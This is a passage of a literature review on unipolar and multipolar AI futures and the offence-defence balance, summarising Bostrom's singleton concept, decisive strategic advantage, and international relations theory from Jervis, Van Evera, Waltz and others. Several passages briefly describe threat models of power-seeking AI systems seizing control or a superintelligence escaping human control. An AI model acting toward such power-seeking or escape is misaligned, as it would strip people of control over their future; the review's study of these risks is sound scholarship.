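# Multipolar and unipolar AI futures, and the balance between attack and defence: what has been written

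## The two questions and the literature on them

Writing on multipolar and unipolar AI futures concerns who would hold power in the world once AI becomes very capable. In a unipolar outcome, one actor (a state, a company or an AI system, for example) can overrule all the others. In a multipolar outcome, several actors keep enough power that none can overrule the rest. Most writers have in mind either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, or superintelligence, which is far more capable than humans in nearly every field. They ask how many independent powers would remain once such systems exist, and whether the systems would help attackers more than defenders. The two questions are linked because an actor that can neither repel nor deter an attack may not stay independent for long.

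### Polarity, singletons and decisive leads

The word "polarity" comes from the study of relations between states. Its most influential use is in Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Are We Still Counting Tanks?*, Waltz borrowed the idea from economics: a world with one dominant state resembles a monopoly, one with two a duopoly, and one with several an oligopoly.

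This older sense of "unipolar" is much weaker than the one in the AI debate. The Hoover Institution uses the word for a system with a single superpower whose military superiority is nearly matchless, and scholars commonly apply it to the United States after the Cold War. But the United States of the 1990s could not have overruled Russia, which had thousands of nuclear warheads, on any matter Russia would fight for. In the AI debate, a unipolar outcome is one where the leader gets its way even against an opponent willing to fight.

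Alliances also complicate the count. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019), a theoretical work on power structures, compares two worlds in which each state is exactly as strong as its counterpart in the other. One world is unipolar because its states cluster around a single hub, and the other is bipolar because its states cluster around two. Whether the United States and its allies count as one power or a dozen therefore affects whether an AI future is unipolar or multipolar, regardless of any assumptions about the technology.

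The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of a singleton before his book *Superintelligence* (2014) set the terms for much of the later debate. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans.

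Bostrom also counts some stranger cases as singletons. If a moral code tells its followers to favour one another, and they can check who complies, outsiders have a selfish reason to join. The code may then spread to everyone, and its followers would together form an "agency" in his broad sense. A singleton can hold as much variety and disagreement below the top level as a liberal state does. On Bostrom's account, every singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, which independent powers may be unable to solve. The concept is broader than the unipolar outcome, because under a universal moral code no particular state, company or machine need be on top. The note is free on Bostrom's website, took up seven pages in the journal that printed it in 2006, and requires no background knowledge.

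A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world if it chooses. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), a free preprint, adopts Bostrom's 2014 definition and adds the requirement that the leader have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. A leader does not meet this requirement if even one rival can reliably retaliate.

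The advantage is a position, while a singleton is an order that whoever holds that position could build or decline to build. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that believers in such a lead expect the leader to use threats or force to shut down every other AI programme, after which nobody could catch up.

### Counting states, companies and AI systems

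Two writers can agree on all these definitions and still misunderstand each other because they are counting different things. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, both count states. Hendrycks and colleagues call their programme of deterrence, nonproliferation and competition the "Multipolar Strategy" and contrast it with a "Monopoly strategy", in which one project secures sole control of advanced AI. Ahmed and Chorev doubt that AI will turn middle powers into independent poles, since the gap between those countries and the great powers may widen. They also think a leading power would face formidable obstacles in turning its AI lead into dominance, including its continued dependence on foreign resources.

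The number of leading AI companies is a separate question from the number of leading states. RAND, an American policy institute, distinguishes competition among the leading AI labs from competition among states in the description of its *Stability* project. The distinction has become hard to ignore because governments depend on private firms for their most capable systems, and the firms do not always want what the governments want. Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, points to the confrontation between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War over the military use of Anthropic's model Claude.

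Philosophers and AI safety researchers tend to count the AI systems themselves. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future, and the actors in their models are AI systems that seek power for themselves. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) warns against giving the number of systems too much weight, because humans could permanently lose power to one system or to many that compete and bargain with each other. He focuses on whether humans have any part in the arrangement.

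A hypothetical case shows how far the counts can differ. Suppose the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage over China and every other country, while four American companies run AI systems with different goals, and no company or system can overrule the others. The outcome is unipolar if we count states but multipolar if we count companies or AI systems. An official in Beijing would care about the count of states. Someone who fears that people will lose control of AI would find little reassurance in any of the counts, since four rival systems could exclude people from control as thoroughly as one.

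How many actors have advanced AI today depends on what is counted. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, finds that no state outside the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer of the technology. It also finds that open-source models keep catching up with the best systems within months, which gives many more users and developers access to advanced AI.

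### Anarchy, and why attack bears on survival

International relations scholars call the world of states anarchic because no authority above states can enforce agreements. A state whose treaty partner cheats cannot sue, as a company could, and has to rely on its own strength and that of its friends. States naturally respond by arming, which leads to the security dilemma, where the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. A singleton would end anarchy by definition. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could take the world "from anarchy to hierarchy", and that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself end up at the top.

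Where nobody enforces the rules, the number of powers that survive depends heavily on who can attack whom successfully. If the leading power can disarm each rival while keeping its own losses bearable, the number of independent powers may fall to one, through war or because the rivals submit when they expect to lose. Several can survive, however unequal their wealth, if each large power can still ruin an attacker after being struck first.

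The political scientist James Fearon expects the existing nuclear powers to survive in this way. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not give anyone a reliable disarming strike or a perfect shield against a well-prepared nuclear adversary. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, cut critical systems off from networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead, while the attacker cannot rehearse the operation under real conditions. Fearon concludes that even a state that gained a huge economic and conventional military lead from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

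Nuclear weapons also show that "successful attack" needs a careful definition. They make it easy to destroy a city and very hard to protect one, yet several nuclear powers have coexisted for decades because destroying a city does not remove the victim's missiles. The number of surviving powers depends on whether attacks take away the victim's ability to resist or retaliate. Many attacks do terrible harm without coming close to that. Fearon worries mainly about attacks of this kind, because AGI might put biological, chemical and radiological weapons within reach of small groups, who could kill a great many people without gaining power over anyone.

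Writers on AI nonetheless use one phrase for all of this, the offence-defence balance, which means how easy attacking is relative to defending, usually measured by what each side must spend to succeed. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first power-seeking AI attacks as soon as it can, and a second survives only if its defences are ready in time, so a balance that tilts towards offence favours a unipolar outcome. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the concept to international relations and military strategy, but uses it to assess whether AI systems on the whole threaten society or protect it. A finding about criminals attacking hospital networks, for example, is little evidence of whether one great power could disarm another.

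The outcome depends on what people want and believe as well as on what states can do. A state strong enough to conquer may prefer not to, and Bostrom thought that broad support for a singleton could build up after a catastrophe, as support for the League of Nations and the United Nations did after the world wars. Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same volume as Fearon, points out that leaders act on what they think a technology can do. Fear of a disarming strike could lead a rival to attack first, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

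### Two bodies of writing

Most of the international relations theory that bears on these questions dates from the 1950s or later. Morton Kaplan gave one of the first formal accounts of polarity in 1957, A. F. K. Organski published his theory of power transitions in 1958, and Robert Jervis's best-known article on the security dilemma appeared in 1978. Scholars in this tradition publish books with university presses and articles in peer-reviewed journals such as *World Politics* and *International Organization*. Many of these works are behind paywalls, but a university library will have them.

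Work on advanced AI and the distribution of power begins in the 2000s. Bostrom's note on singletons grew out of informal remarks he had published in 2002, and his 2014 book brought the topic a wide readership. Since then much of the writing has come out as preprints (papers posted online before or without review), institute reports and forum posts. Nearly all of it is free. Until recently this work and international relations scholarship had little to do with each other. Rendall and colleagues observe that scholars of international relations have written overwhelmingly about narrow AI, which is confined to specific tasks. Their paper is one of the few to draw on both traditions. It is free and fairly easy to read, and its long footnotes make a useful bibliography.

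The texts vary a good deal in how much checking they have had. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security* (2026), a preprint on a political science server, carries a notice that it had not been peer-reviewed when it was posted. The academic philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their paper a draft and ask readers for comments and for literature they have missed. The institutes have their own procedures, which can be light. The RAND volume's editors state that they edited the papers only for consistency and readability, and they did not ask the contributors to agree on a definition of AGI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) candidly describes the method of its August report on AGI and US–China competition as "informed speculation", a description that probably fits a lot of the field.

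Amadori and colleagues rely on blog posts, company announcements, posts on X and a forum page that defines decisive strategic advantage. These are reasonable sources for a survey of what people believe, since they are the believers' own words, but they are not evidence that the beliefs are true. The same few texts also recur in the literature. Rendall and colleagues, like Amadori and colleagues, cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's online essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) for the idea that whoever gets to superintelligence first could take over, so the two papers are not independent sources for that idea.

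The unreviewed work may still be right. Public criticism on a forum can be quick and severe, and peer reviewers cannot check a forecast about machines that do not yet exist. Peer review has not settled the older disputes either. Decades after Waltz, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's essay still objects that military strength does not convert into other kinds of power, citing the American failure in Vietnam. Journals are the better source on how states have behaved, but claims about what superintelligence would change depend on their reasoning, whether they appear in a reviewed article or a good blog post, and readers have to do more of the checking themselves.

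### Collections to start from

The RAND volume, produced with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, in September 2025, is the quickest introduction. It is free and contains five plainly written policy papers in under sixty pages. The contributors disagree in useful ways. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in the long period before AGI, when each side has to guess what the other has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because rivals in a hurry cut corners on safety. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control can work for a technology whose civilian and military forms look alike. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military systems recognisable. The editors' four-page introduction sets out the disagreements well, though the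 editors openly admire Fearon's chapter.

*Geopolitics of AI* (2026), which the historian Hal Brands edited for Johns Hopkins University Press, is much larger, with eighteen chapters. Brands holds that stability in the age of AGI will rest on American advantage. One contributor, Mark Leonard, expects AI to become a commodity, in which case no first mover keeps its lead. Alnajar, who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Peace Research*, calls it the most serious single-volume treatment so far but finds that Brands never properly answers Leonard. Alnajar also notes that the book has no Chinese, Indian or Global South contributors, a real gap in a book about world order. The press appears to have issued an open-access edition, which is worth looking for before buying the book. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* is a free article adapted from one of the chapters.

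Both books mostly count states. A better source on AI systems as the actors is *Multipolar Scenarios*, a page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the argument about AI safety takes place. It defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, and lists 26 posts, all free, that vary widely in difficulty. None of the fifteen most prominent titles mentions states or war. The most prominent post is Andrew Critch's "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like", on how a world of many AI systems could go wrong without any one of them seizing control. Jesse Clifton's posts on how separately built systems would deal with each other are harder and assume some game theory. A newcomer would do better to begin with Katja Grace's "Superintelligence 17", a reading guide to the chapter on multipolar scenarios in Bostrom's book.

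## Offence-defence theory in international relations

### How states that want peace end up arming

Most later work on attack and defence builds on *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), which asks why states that would all prefer peace still arm against one another and sometimes fight. Jervis starts from Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters will catch a stag, and eat well, if every man stays at his post. If one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a meal he likes less and the others go hungry. All the hunters prefer the stag, but staying only makes sense for a man who expects the others to stay, so anyone who voices a doubt gives the rest a reason to leave first.

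For states, the best outcome is that everyone disarms. The second best is to be armed while the others are not, the third is an arms race, and the worst is to be the only one without arms. Jervis found officials reasoning in much the same way. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared three possibilities for railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan: Britain could build alone, Russia could build alone, or both could build, which would leave Britain no better off after spending a lot of money. The memorandum favoured building and did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

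States are also in a worse position than the hunters. A government that wants peace cannot ensure that its successors will too, and its means of protecting itself, unlike bars on a window, often threaten others. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. The Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, recognised Britain's need for the navy but not the threat it posed to Germany. He told the king that if Germany's fleet overtook Britain's, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. But the Germans knew that their colonies and merchant ships were already vulnerable to the British navy.

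Leaders who overlook the security dilemma make it worse. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that only a state planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. On that view, any state that objects to the treaty must be planning aggression. But Jervis thinks reassurance can also be a mistake. In the 1930s the British worried so much about provoking an insecure Germany that they treated Hitler as if his grievances were limited.

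The dilemma is also more severe for states that would suffer badly from a mistake. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to interfere early in its neighbours' politics. Jervis infers that, other things being equal, a world of small states will suffer more from anarchy than a world of large ones.

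### Two variables and four worlds

Jervis then asks when a state can protect itself without alarming others. This depends partly on whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy an opponent's army and take its land than to defend one's own. He splits this into two questions, one about money and one about timing.

The money question is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose the answer is 50 cents. If a rival adds $100 million of arms, the state can restore its safety with $50 million. If that alarms the rival, it needs only $25 million in reply, and the replies keep shrinking until the race ends, with about $200 million spent in total. If the answer is $1.50, the replies grow to $150 million, $225 million and so on until one side runs out of money. The timing question is whether,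 with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb an attack and then respond. If striking first is better, a crisis can become a war that neither side wanted.

Geography and technology largely determine both answers. Oceans, mountains and empty buffer zones help defenders. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which made it harder to supply an invasion in either direction. Jervis argues that even nuclear weapons favour defence, because a state can preserve its ability to retaliate for much less than a rival would have to spend to destroy that ability.

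Jervis's other variable is whether the weapons and postures that protect a country look different from those that threaten one. If they do, peaceful states can recognise each other, get warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons, and agree to ban them. Diplomats between the wars spent much of their time trying to draw this distinction, without success. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, because they protected the battlefield from aircraft. Jervis thinks the line is blurred but real. A state with only forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them poses little threat, and most governments at the interwar conferences did agree that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were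 particularly useful to an attacker.

Together the two variables give Jervis four possible worlds.

| Which side has the advantage | Can states tell offence from defence? | What Jervis expects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | No | Peaceful states behave like aggressors; arms races and first strikes are likely | Europe before 1914, roughly, as its leaders saw it |
| Defence | No | A milder dilemma; peaceful states can often find compatible policies | Most periods of history |
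| Offence | Yes | No security dilemma, but aggression can pay; peaceful states get some warning | A hypothetical one: both superpowers rely on missile submarines, and anti-submarine weapons work very well |
| Defence | Yes | Very little danger | Europe in the decade before 1914, had its leaders understood their weapons; superpowers with submarines that neither can find |

A land-based missile can destroy a city in retaliation or destroy enemy missiles before they are launched, so a rival cannot tell which purpose it is meant for. Submarine missiles are of little use against other submarines, because an attacker first has to find those submarines, which takes separate anti-submarine forces. A state that does without such forces gives some evidence that it is not planning to disarm its rivals.

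Europe before 1914 appears in the table twice because its leaders misjudged their own weapons. They expected attack to win quickly and acted on that belief, although machine guns and trenches had given defenders an overwhelming advantage. In the 1950s leaders made the opposite mistake. They did not realise that the superpowers' bombers and missiles were vulnerable to a first strike, and Jervis thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if they had. In both cases leaders' beliefs mattered more than the facts, a point critics have emphasised.

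*The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article about Jervis's paper, ranks it among the most important works in international relations of recent decades. Jervis's paper is 48 pages long, plainly written and free on a Simon Fraser University website. Readers in a hurry can skip the pages on the missile debates of the 1970s.

### Putting numbers on the balance

Jervis explained how to recognise the balance but not how to calculate it. Twenty years later, Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, proposed two measures. One is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources. The other is the resource advantage an aggressor would need to reach a given chance of conquest. Van Evera thinks conquering is almost never easier than defending, so by "offense dominant" he means only that conquest is easier than usual. He also limits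 the concept to taking and holding territory, which excludes raids.

Van Evera predicts ten effects when conquest gets easier. Among them, ambitious states attack more because they lose less by doing so. Frightened states also expand, because their existing borders no longer protect them. All states resist a neighbour's gains more fiercely, since a small gain can make a large one possible. States are also more tempted to launch surprise attacks and preventive wars (wars started because the attacker expects to be weaker later).

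He explains the temptation with force ratios. Suppose the ratio between two states swings from 2 to 1 in favour of one to 2 to 1 in favour of the other. If an attacker needs 3 to 1 to win, the swing hardly matters, since neither state could conquer the other before or after it. If an attacker needs only 1.5 to 1, the state that could have conquered its rival before the swing could be conquered by that rival after it.

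The other effects he describes concern how governments deal with each other. When conquest is easy, they act first and present rivals with a fait accompli, negotiate less, keep more secrets, and race harder for arms. Finally, states that believe attack has the advantage adopt offensive doctrines, which make conquest easier still.

James Fearon objected that easy conquest should make states careful, because losing a war could destroy them. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few policymakers who ever argued that way. His evidence is three case studies, on Europe and the United States since 1789 and on ancient China. He reports that they support the theory and that the perceived balance had larger effects than the actual one. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are just three cases and Van Evera, who advocates the theory, chose and judged them himself. The article is easy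 to read, and its first nine pages cover most of the list.

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. A higher ratio favours the defender. They apply the measure to whole wars between a particular pair of states and assume that both sides use their forces as well as they can.

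For example, suppose a defender spends $40 billion on its forces, and taking its territory would require an attacking force that costs $120 billion. The ratio is 3. If a new weapon cuts the attacker's cost to $60 billion, the ratio falls to 1.5, a large shift towards offence even though attacking still costs more than defending. An attacker with $100 billion to spend would have failed before the new weapon but would now succeed. To be safe from that attacker again, the defender would have to raise its own spending to about $67 billion. An attacker with $150 billion would have succeeded with or without the new weapon.

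As the $150 billion attacker illustrates, how many independent powers survive depends on their relative budgets as well as on the ratio. A ratio of 3 protects a state from a rival that can spend up to three times as much, but it gives little protection to a state with a tenth of the leader's budget. A world that favours defence can therefore still end up with one dominant power if the powers are unequal enough. The example also treats the ratio as fixed however much both sides spend, which Garfinkel and Dafoe dispute in their own model.

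Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, reports that some critics think nobody can measure such a ratio. They have a point, since the attacker's $120 billion is an estimate about a war that has not happened. Blagden finds one alternative in Stephen Biddle's work, which is to use more concrete quantities such as attackers lost per defender or per unit of territory taken, although historians can count these only after a war.

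### The critics and the replies

The oldest standing criticism of the offence-defence balance is that the concept has no agreed definition. Jack Levy reviewed the literature in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984) and judged the concept too vague to be useful in theoretical work. Different writers had used the term to mean the ease of conquering territory, the characteristics of weapons, the resources an attacker needs or the incentive to strike first.

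Scholars still disagree about what the offence-defence balance includes. Blagden describes a "core" camp that counts only technology, on the grounds that every version of the theory includes it and that adding more factors makes the theory impossible to refute. A "broad" camp, which includes Van Evera, adds geography, the size of forces, diplomacy and domestic politics. On Van Evera's account, a British promise to defend France would shift the European balance towards defence without any change in weapons, while on the core definition the balance would stay the same.

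Sean Lynn-Jones answered Levy and others in *Offense-Defense Theory and Its Critics* (1995). He proposed defining the balance by relative cost, or how much a state must invest in offence to offset what its adversary invests in defence. This definition doesn't require sorting weapons into offensive and defensive ones. A tank, for example, can help both sides, but it shifts the balance towards offence if it helps the attacker more. This answers Levy for anyone who adopts the definition, but many writers have not, so readers have to check what each author means by the balance.

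Keir Lieber doubts that the offence-defence balance explains much about war. Most offence-defence theorists hold that technologies that improve mobility favour attackers and those that improve firepower favour defenders. In *War and the Engineers* (2005), Lieber examined railways, late nineteenth-century artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons. He argued that the side a technology was supposed to favour had rarely determined who won or whether leaders chose to fight.

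The fall of France in 1940 partly supports him. France had tanks too, and Jervis quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie's view that a concentrated French armoured reserve would have been the best way to cut off the German advance through the Ardennes. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, point out that Germany grouped its tanks in independent divisions that could race ahead of the infantry. On both accounts, organisation mattered at least as much as the tanks themselves.

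Bressler and colleagues can account for the example because they count military doctrine as part of the balance. But "the balance" then risks becoming a name for whatever happened to help the attacker. Lynn-Jones makes the more modest claim that technology changes the odds when other things are equal. This seems the better reply, but it also means that we can infer little about any particular war from a technical advantage for offence.

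Another objection is that governments cannot tell whether attack or defence has the advantage. The usual example is 1914. According to Jervis, Bismarck's quick and fairly easy victories had persuaded European governments that attacking worked. Most expected the next war to be easy too, and both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. Instead, the war settled into trench fighting that favoured defence. Britain and France then expected defence to dominate the next war, and in 1940 Germany broke through. Each time, governments had assumed that the next war would be like the last one. Bressler and colleagues list other attackers who expected a swift victory and got years of attrition, among them Japan in Korea in 1592, Germany in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq in Iran in 1980.

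Van Evera answers that a false belief that conquest is easy has the same ten effects as conquest actually being easy. If so, the theory can still explain wars, but nobody can predict them by studying weapons alone. Scholars also dispute whether this belief caused the First World War, the theory's most famous example. Scott Sagan argued in 1986 that the European armies had offensive plans partly because they had allies to rescue, which they could not do from behind their own forts. Lieber argued in 2007 that Germany's leaders expected a long and bloody war and chose it anyway to dominate Europe.

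Jervis's own article contains some evidence that does not fit his theory well. He mentions that the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, feared the consequences of the First World War, though he thinks most leaders expected the winner to benefit. He also admits that his theory does not easily explain how the powers avoided war in a series of earlier crises, when they held much the same beliefs about attack.

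The idea that peaceful states could recognise each other by their weapons has fared worst. Offensive and defensive realists disagree about it. Offensive realists hold that states can never be sure of one another's intentions and will therefore seek as much power as they can get. Defensive realists think that restraint usually makes a state safer, partly because other states can see it. Blagden, drawing on Lieber, reports two arguments for the offensive realist view, that an aggressor can adopt a harmless-looking posture to deceive its victims and that it can later use forces built for defence to attack.

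Jervis had seen part of the problem. He cites the German foreign minister's remark in 1936 that the countries of Central Europe would rethink their policies once German fortifications kept France out. The fortifications could not be used to invade another country, but they made it safer for Germany to threaten its other neighbours.

Defensive realists reply that a state can reveal its motives by changing its military posture. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* calls their account incomplete, because a state must often make itself more vulnerable to aggressive states to prove that it is peaceful. The states that most need to reassure their neighbours may be the least able to take that risk.

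Blagden keeps offence-defence theory except for its claim that states can read each other's intentions. He argues that states compete for many political reasons, and that the balance affects whether a state with a motive to attack thinks it can succeed with acceptable losses. His evidence comes from the offensive realists, who officially dismiss the balance but also hold that oceans stop great powers from dominating distant regions, that blitzkrieg makes conquest possible closer to home, and that states keep seeking ways to destroy each other's nuclear forces. Each of these claims depends on attack being easier in some conditions than in others.

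This is a good argument that the critics themselves need the concept. It does not show that the offence-defence balance predicts wars, and Blagden explains why he does not try to test that directly. In every recorded war, at least one side thought fighting was worth the risk, so studying only wars cannot show how many the balance prevented. His article is open access, and a newcomer who doesn't mind some jargon can follow it.

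### When a stronger offence may leave states better off

Jervis and Van Evera both treat a stronger offence as harmful, but Bressler and colleagues argue that this is true only up to a point. They build on a model by Fearon in which two equal states choose how much to arm and whether to attack.

In its simplest version the arms are fixed. Each state has an income of 1 per period and spends *a* of it on arms. The two states also care about some disputed issues worth *g*, which they split evenly in peacetime. A war eliminates the loser, which gets nothing from then on. The winner takes all of *g*, gains *r* from ruling the loser's territory, pays a cost *c*, and never has to arm again. If each state values the next period at a fraction *d* of the present one, then:

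Value of peace = (1 − *a* + *g*/2) / (1 − *d*)

Value of war = 1 − *a* + *p* × *w* / (1 − *d*), where *w* = *g* − *c* + *d*(1 + *r*)

Here *p* is the chance of winning. For an attacker it rises as offence gets stronger.

Suppose, for illustration, that *d* = 0.9, *a* = 0.2, *g* = 0.2, *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3. Peace is then worth 9 to each state and war is worth 0.8 + 12.5*p*, so a state does better by attacking a peaceful neighbour once its chance of winning passes about 66 per cent. If each state has to spend 0.4 on arms, peace is worth 7 and the threshold falls to about 51 per cent, because a state gives up less by breaking a peace that costs more to maintain.

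In the fuller versions, the states choose how heavily to arm, and a war is a series of operations. When defence is very strong, a small army is enough to deter attack, and both states are well off. As offence improves, each state needs more weapons to deter the other, and both get poorer because weapons can't be consumed or invested. If offence improves enough, deterrence fails and the states fight.

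Beyond that point, further improvements in offence make the wars cheaper. Extra forces raise a state's chance of winning most when attack and defence are evenly matched. When attack has a big advantage, being the attacker matters more than having the larger army, so states arm less. Wars are also shorter, because more of them end in decisive victory rather than stalemate.

As offence gets stronger, welfare, meaning the present value of what each state can expect to receive, falls and then rises again. It is lowest in the middle of the range because states there arm heavily to keep the peace and fight long, destructive wars when it breaks down. Strong defence is still the best case, and strong offence comes second, partly because a decisive war leaves a single state with no rival to arm against. For the polarity debate, this means coexistence can be so expensive for two rivals that each would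 do better on average by gambling on a quick war that leaves one of them in charge.

Bressler and colleagues urge caution about this result because governments have often overrated the offence, and because a federation would end the harms of anarchy without a war. The model also includes only two states, so no third party can come to the weaker side's aid. It counts payoffs to states, and the people a conqueror ends up ruling might judge the outcome differently. The draft is free, and its introduction sets out the argument in a few pages without equations. The rest assumes some game theory.

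Their historical examples include Japan, where hundreds of warlords fought from about 1467 to 1600 because none could conquer and hold much territory. New weapons and better military organisation then allowed three successive leaders to unify the country, and the long peace of the Edo period followed. China's Warring States period ended similarly when the first Qin emperor, helped by better siege technology, conquered all his rivals in nine years. But the model assumes that victory ends the costs of anarchy for good, whereas the Qin dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after unification and civil war returned.

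## Which distribution of power is most peaceful: polarity and power transition

The Japanese and Chinese examples fit an old suspicion that independent powers go on fighting until one of them wins. International relations scholars have argued about this since the 1950s. Some have held that the world is most peaceful with one great power, others with two, and others with many. Much of the writing on AI outcomes repeats their arguments.

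The oldest position, balance-of-power theory, holds that rough equality keeps the peace. Organski and Kugler (1980), who reject the theory, summarise it in *The War Ledger*. When power is about equal, nobody attacks, but a state that becomes much stronger than the others takes advantage of them. The theory treats each state's own strength as more or less fixed, so states prevent any side from overwhelming the rest mainly by changing allies. History does not obviously support the theory. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, points out that many historians blame the First World War on two closely balanced coalitions and the Second on the failure to form a coalition against Germany.

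### Many powers or two

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, give two reasons to prefer many powers. One is that states have more varied dealings with each other when there are more powers. Two powers form one pair, five form ten and eight form twenty-eight. A state that opposes another on one issue will probably want its help on something else, so the two are less likely to become enemies on every issue.

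The other reason is that when there are more powers, each has less attention to give any one rival. Deutsch and Singer assume that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before the two move towards armed conflict. If the minimum is 20 per cent, a world of five equally important powers leaves each able to give every other power 25 per cent, which is enough for a conflict, but in a world of seven each can give only about 17 per cent. The argument holds only if states divide their attention evenly, and a state with one frightening neighbour will give that neighbour more.

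Deutsch and Singer expected multipolar systems to destroy themselves eventually, and thought only that tight two-power systems would break down sooner, which is a more modest claim than people sometimes attribute to them. For historical data they cite Arnold Toynbee's account of Italy, where 70 or 80 city states in 1300 had become ten by 1527. They set aside radical changes in the effectiveness of weapons, which is a large omission for anyone applying their argument to AI. Their definition of stability requires that no nation become dominant, so a peaceful world under a single power would count as a breakdown. The article is short but paywalled, and a free blog post of reading notes from 2008 quotes the main passages.

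Waltz prefers two powers because he thinks they make less dangerous mistakes. Where there are several, nobody is sure who threatens whom or who will deal with a threat, and an ambitious leader can hope, as Bethmann Hollweg and Hitler did, that his opponents will not unite. Waltz (2000) adds in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that a coalition's strength and unity are hard to estimate. The typical mistake among several powers is therefore miscalculation. Two powers watch each other closely and tend to overreact instead, because each sees any loss as the other's gain. Waltz considers overreaction the lesser evil, since at worst it leads to unnecessary arms and perhaps some limited wars. But the limited wars of the Cold War included Korea and Vietnam, which killed millions of people.

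Allies are also less likely to draw a superpower into a war. In 1914 Germany's safety depended on Austria-Hungary, so when Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow. In 1956 Britain and France tried to draw the United States into their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal. The United States refused and put Britain under heavy financial pressure. It could do this because its safety did not depend on either ally.

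Waltz doubts that having two powers was enough to prevent war between them during the Cold War, and gives much of the credit to nuclear weapons. A state facing conventional forces can sensibly attack if it will probably win. Against a nuclear power it would have to be certain of success, since retaliation, even if unlikely, could destroy several of its cities. The Cold War is therefore weak evidence that bipolarity keeps the peace, because the main modern example of a two-power world is also the main example of a nuclear standoff. Waltz also wrote that the Cold War would last as long as the structure that produced it, but it ended soon afterwards, while the Soviet Union still existed. His article is free, takes about half an hour to read and needs no background.

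The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984) separates the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances. Europe in the early 1950s had two dominant powers and two tight blocs. By the early 1970s it still had two dominant powers, but the blocs had loosened. During the Second World War there were two blocs, but the Allied side alone had at least three great powers that needed each other.

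Using data on the major powers from 1816 to 1965, Wayman finds that wars in both centuries were smaller when two states held most of the power, which supports Waltz. In the twentieth century, wars were also more likely when alliances had hardened into two camps, which supports Deutsch and Singer, but the nineteenth-century data do not show this. These are correlations over a few dozen wars at most, and nuclear weapons again complicate the later years. Still, the distinction between how power is divided and how alliances form is useful for AI, because if two AI powers dominate, alliances could be either rigid blocs or shifting partnerships. The paper is free from the University of Michigan, and readers can skip the statistics.

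### One power

The end of the Cold War left a single superpower, and most scholars expected rivals to appear soon. Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that American dominance would instead be durable and peaceful. No other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so the contest for leadership that had caused earlier wars was over. The United States also had the means and the motive to calm regional disputes, and weaker states would find it easier to side with the leader than to arm against it. He thought the main danger was that the United States would lose interest.

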